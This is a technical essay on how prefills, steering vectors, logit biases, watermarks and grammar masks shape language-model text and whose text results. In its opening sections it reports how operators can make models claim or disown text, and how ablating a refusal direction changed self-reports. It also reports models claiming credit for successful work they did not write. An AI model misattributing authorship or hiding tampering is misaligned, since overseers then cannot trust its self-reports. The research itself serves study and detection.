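The same training also suppresses the reports. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that is associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. A model's reports about itself thus depend on both the trace of what happened and its learned habits of talking about itself, and an operator can change those habits without changing the trace.

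### Inserted text in ordinary use

Outside the laboratory, operators insert text more often than vectors. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models recognise inserted text. They used harmless preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games, so that a model would not disown the text merely because it was shocking. They asked each question in seven wordings and kept it only if the model always made the same choice.

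Then they inserted text, written as if by the model, that argued for the other option. They put it in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or in a complete earlier reply. They recorded whether the model returned to its usual preference, then asked it whether any of the text had been inserted.

Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned text that nobody had touched. With the strongest prompting, it recognised 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. Recognising the text and resisting it often came apart:

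| Where the text was inserted | Recognised it but went along with it | Claimed it but returned to its usual preference |
|---|---|---|
| start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| earlier reply | 4% | 28% |

In the right-hand column, the model abandons the inserted view but still says that it wrote the passage. The functional sense of "own" is based on the model's stable dispositions, so its return to its usual preference is better evidence here than its claim of authorship. Wang and colleagues found that an unfamiliar style mainly affected whether a model flagged the text, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether it returned to its own preference.

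On longer programming tasks, some models appeared to rely on cruder cues to identify their own work. GPT-5.2 and Gemini models were more likely to claim successful work than failed work, so they may have been assigning credit as much as recognising authorship. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in messages from GPT-5.2. Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all the work, including most of its own successful solutions.

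### What a claim of ownership is worth

The figures for Opus 4.5 allow a rough calculation. Suppose the model is as likely to have written a passage as somebody else is to have inserted it. In the preference tests, the model claimed all of its own text and between 65% and 91% of the inserted text. If it says that it wrote the passage, the probability that it did rises from 50% to somewhere between 52% and 61%. A denial is worth far more, because in those tests the model never disowned its own text. (Opus 4.6 on the programming problems shows that this can't be relied on elsewhere.)

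These figures assume that nobody has tampered with the activations. An operator with access to them can weaken both kinds of evidence. Lindsey made Opus 4.1 claim words it hadn't chosen, and G. and Lindsey made Llama disown answers it had chosen. In each case the transcript looked the same as before. The model invented the short story about bread to explain a plan it never had, so the story doesn't support its claim.

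When the steered model said it meant "bread", it was arguably right about what it was inclined to say, though mistaken about where the word came from. In a related experiment, Lindsey used the same instruction and the same kind of injection but let the models answer for themselves, and they named a word related to the injected concept more often than chance. So a steered Opus 4.1 might well have said "bread" even if nobody had inserted it.

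This reply has two problems. First, when the model answered for itself, injection worked best at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network, but injecting there didn't make the model claim the prefilled word. Steering a model towards a word and making it claim the word are therefore partly separate, and an operator could do one without the other. Second, the inclination came from the operator. Without the vector, Opus 4.1 disowned "bread", and that disposition is the one that counts as its own in the functional sense.

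So self-attribution does track something inside the model, which makes it evidence of ownership. But it is evidence only for someone who knows that nobody altered the activations, and a reader with only the transcript doesn't know that.

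## Logit edits: word biases and watermarks

A logit edit changes the model's final scores for possible next tokens without changing the activations that produced them. An operator can use one to put a particular word into the text or to watermark the text regardless of its topic, so logit edits are a good test of whether where an intervention occurs determines whose text results.

### A bias on one word

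OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* describes a setting called logit_bias. The operator assigns chosen tokens numbers from −100 to 100, and the software adds each number to its token's logit before sampling. According to OpenAI, numbers between −1 and 1 make a token somewhat more or less likely, while −100 should rule it out and 100 should make it the only choice.

It is less clear which current models still accept logit bias. OpenAI warns that support varies, particularly among newer reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden text before they answer. Microsoft, which also offers OpenAI's models, says in documentation covering models up to GPT-5.5 that reasoning models don't support logit bias. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting and requests for token probabilities whenever reasoning is on, but doesn't mention logit bias. OpenAI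 still lists GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which are not reasoning models and are more likely to accept it. Anyone who runs an open model on their own machines can edit the logits freely.

If a token has probability p and the operator adds b to its logit, the new probability q and the departure D in bits are

q = p·eᵇ / (1 − p + p·eᵇ)

D = (q·b − ln(1 − p + p·eᵇ)) / ln 2

In the colour example, "red" starts at 0.10. Adding 3 multiplies its weight by e³ ≈ 20.1, to 2.01, while the other words keep their combined weight of 0.90. "Red" now has 2.01 out of 2.91, or about 0.69, and the departure is about 1.45 bits. Other biases give these results:

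| Added to the logit of "red" | Probability of "red" | Probability of "blue" | Departure in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 2.82 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.0003 | 3.32 |

"Blue" is 2.4 times as likely as "green" in every row, so a bias of any strength leaves the model's relative probabilities for the other words unchanged.

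The software adds the same number to a word's logit at every step, whether or not the word fits there. In a help article, OpenAI gives the example of a microwave recipe website whose owner wants the word "microwave" to appear. A bias of 1 often had no visible effect, 5 worked, and 10 produced the word too often. Suppose, for illustration, that "microwave" has a probability of 1 in 100,000 at a typical point in a recipe. Under the formula, a bias of 5 raises that to about 1 in 700, so the bias matters mainly where the word was already plausible. A bias of 10 raises it to 18%, or about every sixth token.

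### What the model does with the word

At the edited step, the model contributes only the original scores to the choice of "red" over "blue". No layers run after the bias is added, so the model can't interpret, refuse or reason from it at that token.

The chosen token then joins the input, and every later token is the model's response to it. In an example from OpenAI's help article, GPT-3.5 Turbo would almost always follow "Once upon a" with "time", so the developer bans that word (with two entries, since "time" with a space in front is a separate token). The model instead continues "midnight dreary, while I pondered, weak and weary", as in the opening of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", so the text becomes a poem rather than a fairy tale. The ban directly accounts for little beyond "midnight", because once that word is in place, an unedited model would very likely continue with "dreary" too.

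Banning a token can also leave the meaning of the text unchanged. In another of OpenAI's examples, the user has no pot, so the developer bans the token for "pot", and the recipe may then say "saucepan". OpenAI presents this as a good result, but a user without a pot may not have a saucepan either. The recipe still calls for something to boil water in, and the model uses the next-best word for it. If the prompt had included the fact that the user has no pot, the model could have used it to suggest a different dish.

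In the colour example, the model might follow "My favourite colour is red" by explaining that red is warm and lively. It would do the same whether "red" came from the bias, from chance or from an experimenter typing it into the reply. The model computed the activations saved from earlier positions without any edit, and the draw adds only the token, so the model is in the same state in all three cases.

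The prefill experiments therefore apply to logit edits as well. If an operator used a bias of 100 to make Claude Opus 4.1 answer "bread" to the sentence about the crooked painting, the model would presumably disown the word, as it did when Lindsey inserted it. It would have much less reason to disown "red", which it says in 10 of 100 runs without the bias and in 69 with it. Nothing in the later computation distinguishes the 10 from the other 59, so the model could not tell by introspection whether the bias caused a particular "red". Over a longer text, the model could notice a pattern, such as a recipe with "microwave" in every line, and comment on it, but the bias would still apply to the next token.

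### A watermark in the same place

A watermark is a statistical pattern that lets somebody with a secret key recognise a model's text later. One well-known design, the green-list watermark, adds numbers to the logits just as a word bias does:

1. The software combines the preceding token with the secret key to get a starting number for a random-number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into two halves. One half is the green list (the name has nothing to do with the colours in the example). The split looks random, but the same key and the same preceding token always give the same one.
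3. The software adds a constant to the logit of every token on the green list.
4. Softmax and the draw follow as usual, and the chosen token determines the list for the next step.

To check a text, the holder of the key works out the list at each position again and counts how many tokens were on it. This requires the text and the key, but not the model. If G of T tokens were on their lists, the test statistic is

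z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

Unmarked text should have about half its tokens on the lists, which gives a z near zero. If 140 of 200 tokens are on them, z is about 5.7, which unmarked text would reach by chance less than once in ten million tries.

Suppose the constant is 3, the same as the bias on "red". The table shows the colour example with two possible lists, each of which also contains half of the "other words" by probability:

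| | No edit | Bias of 3 on "red" | Watermark, "blue" on the list | Watermark, "green" and "red" on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| green | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| red | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| other words | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Departure in bits | 0 | 1.45 | 0.51 | 0.97 |

An observer may be unable to tell from a single step which kind of edit the operator used. If "red" were the only one of the three colours on the watermark's list, the watermark would raise its probability to 0.59, not far below what the deliberate bias achieves. The difference appears over many steps, because the bias favours "red" every time, while the watermark favours an arbitrary half of the vocabulary that changes with the preceding token.

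Google's SynthID-Text changes how the next token is sampled, without changing the model's scores. It draws several candidate tokens from the model's own distribution, sometimes drawing the same token more than once. The candidates then compete in a knockout tournament. For each round, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to assign a random-looking value to every token in the vocabulary. The candidate with the higher value in each pair advances, with ties broken at random, and the winner of the final round becomes the next token. To detect the watermark, the holder of the key checks whether the tokens in a text have unusually high values.

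The simplest case has two candidates, one round, and values of 0 or 1. Let m be the total probability of all the tokens with value 1. A token with probability P(v) then wins with probability

P(v)·(2 − m) if its value is 1

P(v)·(1 − m) if its value is 0

With the same two splits of the vocabulary as in the table, when "blue" has value 1, m is 0.625 and the probability of "blue" rises from 0.60 to 0.825. When "green" and "red" have value 1 instead, m is 0.375 and the probability of "blue" falls to 0.375. The average of the two probabilities is exactly 0.60. The same holds for every word and every pair of opposite splits, so averaged over all possible keys, this tournament returns the model's own distribution. The green-list watermark doesn't, and in the table the average for "blue" over the two lists is only about 0.50, because adding a constant to the logits helps unlikely words more than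 likely ones.

### An edit with a message and an edit without one

The word bias and the green-list watermark both add numbers to the logits after the last layer, but the word bias leaves less of the text the model's own, so authorship depends on more than where an intervention acts. An operator who adds 3 to "red" decides what the text will say about colour, while adding 3 to a pseudo-random half of the vocabulary involves no such decision. The watermark does carry a signal that the text came from this model, but only the holder of the key can read it, and it isn't part of what the text tells anyone else.

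A watermark still changes which words appear. In the table, a word the model would have chosen 60% of the time drops to 7% under one of the lists. These biases don't always cancel out, either. If the list depends only on the key and the preceding token, the same list applies every time after "My favourite colour is". With some keys, a chatbot would keep telling people that its favourite colour was green, and to them this would look just like a preference somebody had given it.

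The reply is right about the model's share of the text. A watermarked answer departs from the baseline under the second of the five questions, and that departure counts whatever its purpose. But the share the model loses doesn't go to the operator. Nobody chose "green" over "blue", the operator probably doesn't know about the choice, and a new key could reverse it. Chance already decides between the two words whenever an unmarked model draws a token, and nobody would credit the random-number generator as a co-author. SynthID-Text's tournament is very close to chance in this respect, because it replaces a draw that nobody can reproduce with one that can be reproduced only with the key.

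Suppose an operator tries a thousand watermark keys and keeps one because it favours "red" after "My favourite colour is". Another operator gets the same key by chance. Both chatbots produce "red" equally often, because the key makes the same edit in the same place and shifts the probabilities equally far from the baseline. Yet only the first operator has put "red" into the text. So we can work out the model's share from the distributions, but the operator's share also depends on how the operator arrived at the edit.

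### Steering style through the logits

The method that An and colleagues published in January 2026 comes between a bias on one word and a watermark. The operator wants a reading level or a tone and doesn't mind which words supply it. The method favours tokens typical of labelled texts, which for reading level are news articles rewritten for elementary, intermediate and advanced learners of English. Each token gets a score for each label:

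score = (log-odds of the token in texts with the label − log-odds in the other texts) / standard error

Dividing by the standard error keeps rare tokens from getting high scores by chance. At each step, the software takes the 100 tokens that the model rates highest and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the best scores, which multiplies their odds relative to the other tokens by about 4.5.

They tested it on two Llama models, with GPT-4o judging whether each text had the intended level or tone. There were three levels and three tones:

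| | Prompt only | Logit edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reading level, Llama 3.1 8B | 37.1% | 84.5% |
| Reading level, Llama 3.2 1B | 28.9% | 71.1% |
| Politeness, Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7% | 77.2% |
| Politeness, Llama 3.2 1B | 49.5% | 79.2% |

Three human readers also recognised the reading levels, though less reliably. They correctly identified 78% of elementary texts, 63% of intermediate texts and 73% of advanced texts. When the target was a toxic text, the edit produced one 38% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the prompt alone.

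The advantage over prompting is probably weak evidence about chatbots, because both Llama models were base versions, which have had no training in following instructions. Prompts to write at an elementary level barely changed their vocabulary. But the lack of training also means that the edited models produced elementary English largely without the instruction-following that prompting relies on.

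Accuracy on reading level fell to 65% when the constant was 1.0 instead of 1.5. It also fell with constants above 1.5, which An and colleagues attributed to words that were typical of the level but didn't fit the sentence. At a step where the favoured tokens hold half the probability, adding 1.5 causes a departure of 0.31 bits, less than a quarter of what the bias on "red" causes. Over the 650 tokens allowed for an elementary text, this could add up to about 200 bits, although many steps have one obvious next token and contribute almost nothing.

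An and colleagues also tested, in effect, whether it matters which tokens the software raises. They shuffled the scores randomly among the tokens and changed nothing else, so the software raised an arbitrary half of the candidates. This is close to a green-list watermark, except that the scores stay the same from one token to the next. Accuracy fell by 28 to 46 percentage points on reading level and by 25 to 36 on politeness. When they used the scores for advanced texts to aim for elementary ones, accuracy on that level fell from 91.7% to 9.5%, far below the one in three expected from guessing. The software made the same kind of edit in the same place with the same constant each time, but the text took on the style the operator wanted, lost most of it, or moved towards the opposite style depending on which tokens were raised.

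The model still does most of the composing. It proposes the 100 candidates, and its own scores still count within the favoured half. In sample passages about the Amazon, some favoured words were already the model's first choice, while others ranked first only because of the edit. In the advanced passage, the words that the edit moved into first place include "exploitation", "prosperity" and "revenue". That passage sets environmentalists against capitalists, while the elementary one simply calls for saving the forest. An and colleagues picked these samples for readability, and random sampling also contributed to the differences, so they don't prove that the choice of style changed the argument. But each promoted word becomes input for the next step, and a text that has just used "revenue" is more likely to continue about economics.

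The scores can also favour subjects unrelated to the style. "Million", "billion" and "money" are among the ten tokens most typical of elementary texts. The politeness scores come from requests on websites, and the 50 most typical polite tokens include "map" and "maps" as well as "thanks" and "please". An operator who uses this method to make text more polite therefore also makes mentions of maps slightly more likely wherever they are already plausible. This is not a message from the operator, just as it wouldn't be if a watermark key happened to favour the same words.

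## Token masks: when a grammar decides which words are possible

Many programs that use a language model can't read ordinary prose. A booking system may need the date and the number of guests as JSON, a text format that puts each value in a named field, and one missing bracket can make the reply useless. A token mask prevents this by making invalid text impossible to produce. It is the strictest of the four interventions, but it doesn't necessarily change the text the most.

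### From a grammar to a list of allowed tokens

Programmers describe valid text with a grammar, a set of rules for building it out of smaller parts. In JSON's grammar, for example, an object opens with a brace, a colon follows each field name, and every open brace must eventually close. The text so far is called the prefix. Before each draw, the software checks which tokens in the vocabulary could be added to the prefix and still allow a valid completion. The mask removes all other tokens and rescales the probabilities of those that remain.

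As Zhang and colleagues explain, the software keeps track of its place in the grammar and compares the symbols that may come next with the model's vocabulary, so it doesn't need to reread the whole prefix each time. It allows the token that ends the reply only once the text is complete and valid. The guarantee therefore covers only finished texts. A reply that reaches a length limit may stop partway through an object, and a valid object may still contain a wrong answer.

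The grammar determines the token mask without involving the model. Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove in *Attention Meets Reachability* that two grammars describing the same set of texts allow the same tokens after every prefix, even if one requires far more computation. Reorganising a grammar's rules therefore can't change the model's answer as long as the same texts remain valid, whereas rewording a prompt can.

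### The departure at one step

Let Z be the total probability that the model already gave to the allowed tokens. Each allowed token then has the new probability Q(v) = P(v)/Z, and every other token has zero. Putting this into the formula for the departure gives

D = Σᵥ Q(v) · log₂( Q(v) / P(v) ) = Σᵥ Q(v) · log₂( 1 / Z ) = −log₂ Z

The last step works because the new probabilities add up to 1. The cost of a mask depends only on how much probability it removes, and not on how many tokens it bans. In the colour example:

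| Words the mask allows | Z | Departure in bits | New probability of "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue, green, red | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| green, red | 0.35 | 1.51 | 0.29 |
| red | 0.10 | 3.32 | 1 |

The first mask may ban tens of thousands of tokens outright, yet it changes the distribution less than adding 1 to the logit of "red", which changes it by 0.11 bits.

A mask also enforces a ban at a single step with the smallest possible departure from the model's distribution P. The masked distribution Q departs from P by −log₂ Z. Any other distribution R that uses only allowed tokens departs from P by that amount plus its departure from Q, so its total can't be smaller. The mask keeps "green" 2.5 times as likely as "red", as it was under P, and changing that ratio would increase the departure.

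Suppose now that the operator wants the colour as a JSON object, and that nothing in the prompt mentions JSON. The probabilities below are invented and treat each piece as one token:

| Text so far | What the mask allows next | Z | Departure in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | an opening brace | 0.01 | 6.64 |
| { | "colour": | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| {"colour": | "blue", "green" or "red" | 0.95 | 0.07 |
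| {"colour": "green" | a closing brace | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Nearly all of the 7.7 bits come from punctuation and a field name, and the mask hardly changed the choice of colour. A large departure therefore doesn't by itself mean that the operator has replaced the content of the model's reply. Real replies can show the same pattern. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) plotted Z for one JSON answer to an algebra problem. It stayed below 0.53 throughout and was close to zero at the first few tokens. They call the departure summed over a whole reply a "projection tax".

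### Why the allowed texts change too

A mask preserves the relative probabilities the model assigns to the allowed tokens at a single step, but over several steps it generally changes the relative probabilities of the allowed texts.

A model that writes five binary digits with no preference between 0 and 1 gives each of the 32 possible strings a probability of 1/32. If a grammar requires any string starting with 1 to contain only 1s, 17 strings are valid: the 16 that start with 0, and 11111. The model should then produce each valid string with probability 1/17, or about 6%.

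With the mask, both digits are possible at the start, so half of the time the model draws a 1. After that 1, the mask bans 0 at every step, so the string has to be 11111. That string therefore has a probability of 1/2, while each of the other 16 has a probability of 1/32. All 17 strings should be equally likely, but the mask makes this one 16 times as likely as any other.

In general, the probability of a valid text x under the mask is

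P(x) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ)

where Z₁ to Zₙ are the values of Z along the way. For strings starting with 0, every Z is 1. For 11111, four of them are 1/2, which raises its probability 16-fold. Masking thus favours the texts on whose way it had to intervene most.

The correct distribution keeps the model's preferences among valid texts exactly as they were. It removes the invalid texts and raises the probability of all the others by the same factor:

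P(x | valid) = P(x) / (sum of P(y) over all valid texts y)

An operator could get this distribution by letting the model write freely and discarding invalid texts until it produces a valid one. This takes about two attempts on average for the binary strings, but a million if only one text in a million is valid.

To sample from the model's own distribution over valid texts token by token, the software would have to weight each possible next token by the probability the model gives it times the chance that the model, writing freely from there, would produce a valid text. After a first 0 that chance is 1, and after a first 1 it is 1/16, so the first digit should be 1 with probability 1/17. A mask treats every chance above zero as if it were 1. Alpay and Senturk show that the error at a step depends on how much this chance varies among the allowed tokens. If the chance is the same for all of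 them, the mask makes no error at that step.

The mask changes the model's distribution more than the grammar requires. For the binary strings, the correct distribution is log₂(32/17) ≈ 0.91 bits from the model's own. The masked one is 2 bits away, more than twice as far, even though each step made the smallest change that the rule required.

### Going back: AdapTrack

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and Li, 2025) gives an example from programming. A code model has to complete a line that computes the rank of a matrix with version 2.0 of the PyTorch library. It assigns a probability of 57.44% to matrix_rank, a function that no longer exists in this version, and 19.21% to its replacement, linalg.matrix_rank. It assigns only 0.20% to matrix_power, which exists but does something else.

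With a mask, matrix_power is the most likely result, at 57.70%. The model starts with the token "matrix", which the mask must allow because some valid names begin that way. After "matrix_", the model gives "rank" a probability of 99.59%. The mask bans "rank", and most of the remaining probability is on "power". The mask therefore changes the replacement from 96 times as likely as matrix_power to about a third as likely.

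A programmer in this position would delete "matrix_" and start again, and AdapTrack does much the same. When part of a branch turns out to be invalid, it lowers the estimated probability of every earlier choice that led there. Here the probability of starting with "matrix" should fall from 60.46% to 0.55%. AdapTrack therefore keeps "matrix" with a probability of 0.55/60.46, or about 0.9%, and otherwise goes back and picks another token.

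On the binary strings, the procedure gets the right answer. Each banned 0 it finds after a first digit of 1 lowers the probability of starting with 1, from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and finally 1/17. The result is less exact in larger cases. The proof covers only the texts a run has explored, and the method treats untried branches as fully valid.

The main test used 419 functions that TensorFlow, another programming library, moved to longer names in its second version. The model couldn't tell which version was in use, but the mask followed the list of valid names. These are the shares of correct first answers when the software always took the likeliest token:

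| Test and model | No constraint | Mask | AdapTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| New TensorFlow names, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 6.0% | 11.0% | 50.6% |
| Functions in 1,000 real GitHub files, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 21.7% | 35.6% | 49.3% |
| General programming problems, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 65.4% | 64.2% | 69.2% |

The large gains come from cases chosen because the problem is severe there. On ordinary programming problems, the gains are a few points at most, and one of the four models did no better with AdapTrack than with no constraint. Going back also takes more computation. In the new-names test, the software ran the model about 60% more often than with a plain mask.

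### Learning the correction in advance

AdapTrack finds dead ends again each time it writes a text. SHIM, the method in *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026), tries to predict them instead. It estimates the missing factor, which is the chance that a text will end up valid after a given token. The paper illustrates the problem with the same binary strings, but with 00000 as the favoured one.

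They let the model write 1,000 texts without a mask and record, for every token, the text's position in the grammar and whether the finished text was valid. A very small model then learns to estimate from that position how likely the text is to end up valid. Its input also includes how much of the current word has been written, because tokens rarely match whole words. In their example, after "(bv" the grammar allows three operators, bvand, bvlshr and bvor, although no complete operator has appeared yet. During writing, the software adds the logarithm of the estimate to the logit of each allowed token. This combines the mask with a soft logit edit and is more faithful to the model than the mask alone.

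Özgü and colleagues tested this with Mistral-7B on 14 small grammars for formulas about strings of bits. They compared it with plain masking and with ASAp, an older method that samples repeatedly and learns from its dead ends. The distances in this table are averages over their results. They measure KL divergence from the correct conditional distribution to the one each method produces, so zero would be perfect:

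| Method | Average distance | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mask | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |

ASAp needs many samples to converge and had only 100 per grammar, so its figure may understate its performance. Results on four database queries were mixed. Plain masking stayed closest on the only query that joined two tables, with a distance of 0.251 compared with 0.375 for logistic regression.

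Özgü and colleagues could measure distance only on valid texts that the unconstrained model had produced among 1,000 samples, and SHIM learns from samples of the same kind. If a model almost never writes valid text by itself, SHIM has little to learn from and researchers have little to check it against, even though the mask intervenes most in those cases.

### Drafting freely first

Reddy and colleagues keep the mask unchanged but have the model write an unconstrained draft first. The model then writes the final answer under the mask, with the draft in its input. Because the draft already contains the solution, the model should be less likely to continue in prose, and Z should be higher at each step.

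In their algebra example, the model has to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and give the result in a JSON object with a single answer field. Under the mask, it answers 27 with a probability of 0.46, which is the intermediate value of 2x − 1. With a draft, it gives the correct answer, 14, with a probability close to 1.

Averaged over six models and four sets of problems, drafting raised accuracy from 32.9% to 43.5%. The smallest model, with a billion weights, went from 15.24% to 39.04% on school mathematics. Reddy and colleagues also checked whether the mask was to blame for the losses or whether merely asking for JSON was enough. These are results on MATH500, a set of harder problems:

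| Model size | No mask, plain prompt | No mask, prompt describes the JSON | Mask | Draft, then mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
| 7B | 71.4% | 71.2% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| 14B | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

Enforcing the format reduces accuracy a great deal, while describing it has little effect. Reddy and colleagues attribute the loss to the rescaling of probabilities when Z is low. But the JSON object in the algebra example also leaves the model no room to work through the problem before answering, as it could in a free answer. The answer 27 looks more like unfinished working than a preference distorted by rescaling. At least some of the benefit of a draft may come from giving the model room to calculate. A fairer test would compare the draft with a mask that allows a long reasoning field before the answer.

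The two stages can use different models. Reddy and colleagues report that when a 7B model drafted answers to the school problems and a 1.5B model put them into JSON, about 91% were right, compared with 86% for a masked 14B model. In such a text, the first model supplies the solution, the second chooses the tokens, and the grammar supplies most of the punctuation.

### Does "intent" mean more than a distribution?

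Li and colleagues say that AdapTrack avoids distorting the model's "output intent". Formally, they mean only the conditional distribution above. In everyday use, however, an intention persists when one way of achieving it is blocked. The programmer who deletes "matrix_" still wants the rank of the matrix and looks for another way to get it.

AdapTrack has no access to any such purpose. It moves to the next most likely text, whatever that text does. It often arrives at the right function because the model's second choices tend to serve the same end as its first. The model's disposition therefore concerns what the code does as well as how its names are spelled, and it counts as the model's own in the functional sense. One could call it an intention in a thin sense, though it is still fully contained in the model's distribution.

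A mask can also force a large departure from the model's preferred words and still fit its plan. Zhang and colleagues asked a large model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to write in TileLang, a small language for programming graphics chips. Every time, it wrote T.Buffer, a name from a neighbouring language, where TileLang needs T.Tensor. The model may well have planned the code correctly and only got the name wrong. A mask that allows only names that exist overrides an almost unanimous preference here, but the result probably fits the plan better. When Zhang and colleagues restricted column and table names in database queries to those in the database, the share of queries that returned the right result rose from 76% to 100%.

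AdapTrack and drafting also differ on the algebra problem. If AdapTrack worked perfectly, it would reproduce what the model tends to answer in the rare replies that begin with a brace and go straight to the result, which could easily be 27. Drafting produces 14 by changing the distribution before the mask applies. It preserves what the model concludes when it has room to think, but not what it would have written without a draft. Anyone who says the model "really" meant 14 is claiming that something stays the same across prompts, formats and amounts of working, not just describing the distribution after one prompt. Establishing that would require varying all three.

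The conditional distribution describes what a model would write if its text merely happened to satisfy the constraint, which can differ from what it would write if told about the constraint. A model told which version of TensorFlow was installed might distribute its answers quite differently, just as telling it about the missing pot could have changed the recipe. No method that works only on the probabilities can recover the effect of that information.

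### Field names that work as instructions

A mask can add words to the text a model works from, though it gives the model no reasons for what to write. If a schema (the list of fields an object must have) requires a field called "steps", the mask forces that name into the reply, and the model then processes it like any other text before filling in the value.

Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, tested whether the name matters. The reply had one field for reasoning and one for the answer. In the neutral version the reasoning field was called "steps". In the other its name was "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps". Le placed this wording in the field name that the mask enforced, in the description of the format in the prompt, in both, or in neither. The figures are correct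 answers on school mathematics, in per cent, for four of the seven models:

| Model | Neither | Enforced name only | Prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3 | 89.1 | 84.2 | 88.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.4 | 69.8 | 77.0 | 76.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 15.4 | 13.7 | 23.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.5 | 48.5 | 63.5 | 68.5 |

The enforced name alone helped five of the seven models and harmed two. For Llama-3.2-3B, the same words lowered the score by 12 points when only the mask supplied them, but were part of its best result when the prompt also included them. The reason may be that, in the mask-only case, the prompt described a field called "steps" and the mask then inserted an unexpected sentence into the model's reply instead.

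The evidence that the wording works as an instruction is weaker than the evidence that it has an effect. Le tried only one instructional name, and it is much longer than the neutral one. Testing a meaningless name of the same length would show how much of the change comes from the meaning of the words. On MATH500, most of the effects were too small to distinguish from chance, although the DeepSeek model fell from 41.8% to 24.0% with the enforced name alone. That model's gain on school mathematics turned into a loss of 13 points when Le drew tokens at random instead of always taking the most likely one.

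Even so, the departure at the moment of forcing can't explain these results. The mask gives the model no choice about a field name, whether short or long. The differences arise afterwards, in a field where the model can write nearly anything, and they depend on how each model interprets the name. An operator who forces such a name is using the mask to deliver a prompt that appears as the model's own text. The answer to the question about uptake therefore differs between a banned token and a forced sentence, although the same software produces both.

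### Training the model under the mask

AdapTrack and SHIM correct the output of a fixed model, while *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to need less correction. The paper illustrates the kind of error this is meant to avoid. A model assigns high probability to "great" and "huge", but the grammar allows neither. It picks "real" from the unlikely words that remain, and the sentence ends with "real disaster". After training, the model writes "major success" instead.

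For each input, the model writes four candidates under the mask. A frozen copy of the original model then scores them without the mask, because rescaling can give a text a high masked probability even if every step of it was unlikely before masking. The score gives equal weight to how likely the candidate is under the original model and how well that model could reconstruct the input from it. The second part penalises vague answers. Training then makes the better candidates more likely, without anyone having to supply correct answers.

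Tuccio and colleagues tried this with Llama models of three sizes on translation into written sign-language glosses, classifying scientific abstracts, and finding names in text. Accuracy under the mask rose by 9.8 points on average compared with the untrained models. On the glosses, the smallest model's score rose from 0.342 to 0.570 on a scale from 0 to 1. They trained each configuration only once, so it is unclear how much the results vary between runs. Each new grammar also requires new training.

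Preserving a model's preferences can make its answers less useful. When Tuccio and colleagues rewarded candidates only for being likely under the original model, the smallest model's score for classifying abstracts fell from 0.384 to 0.288. With both halves of the candidate score, it reached 0.394. The added half, which reversed the drop, was a standard the researchers chose.

GrammarRL also makes it harder to tell what the mask has displaced. If training works as intended, the new model gives more probability to valid tokens, so Z rises and the mask's measured departure falls, partly because the model itself has moved towards the grammar. The text may still depart from the original model as much as before, or more, because the operator has made part of the change by training the weights before generation instead of by masking tokens at each draw.

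## Where one kind of intervention turns into another

Prompts, steering vectors, logit edits and masks can replace one another, just as training can replace part of what a mask does. Some of these conversions are exact and can be shown in one line of algebra, while others preserve the text but not the model's internal computation.

### Steering at the last layer

The logits z are a matrix W multiplied by the final activation h. W has a row for each token in the vocabulary and a column for each number in h. If the operator adds a vector u to h, then

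W(h + u) = Wh + Wu = z + Wu

Wu has one number per token and doesn't depend on the text, so steering at the last layer is a logit edit with b = Wu.

For almost every logit edit b, no steering vector u produces the same change. In Llama 3.1 8B, h has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so the operator chooses 4,096 numbers when steering but about 128,000 when editing logits.

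A toy model shows what goes wrong. Suppose h is a single number, and W's entries are 2 for "blue", 1 for "green", −1 for "red" and 0 for the other words. To favour "red", the operator has to lower h:

| Added to h | blue | green | red | other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| −0.3 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| −1 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| −3 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

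At −1, "green" is now more likely than "blue", whereas a bias on "red" would have kept "blue" 2.4 times as likely as "green". With thousands of numbers in h, the operator can target "red" much more precisely, but raising it still tends to raise tokens with similar rows in W, perhaps "crimson" and "scarlet".

"Green" rises slightly before it falls. A word gains probability as long as its logit rises faster than the average, weighted by the current probabilities. As steering gets stronger, that average rate increases until it exceeds the rate for every word except those with the largest shift. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that this happens in a simplified model and find the same rise and fall in real ones.

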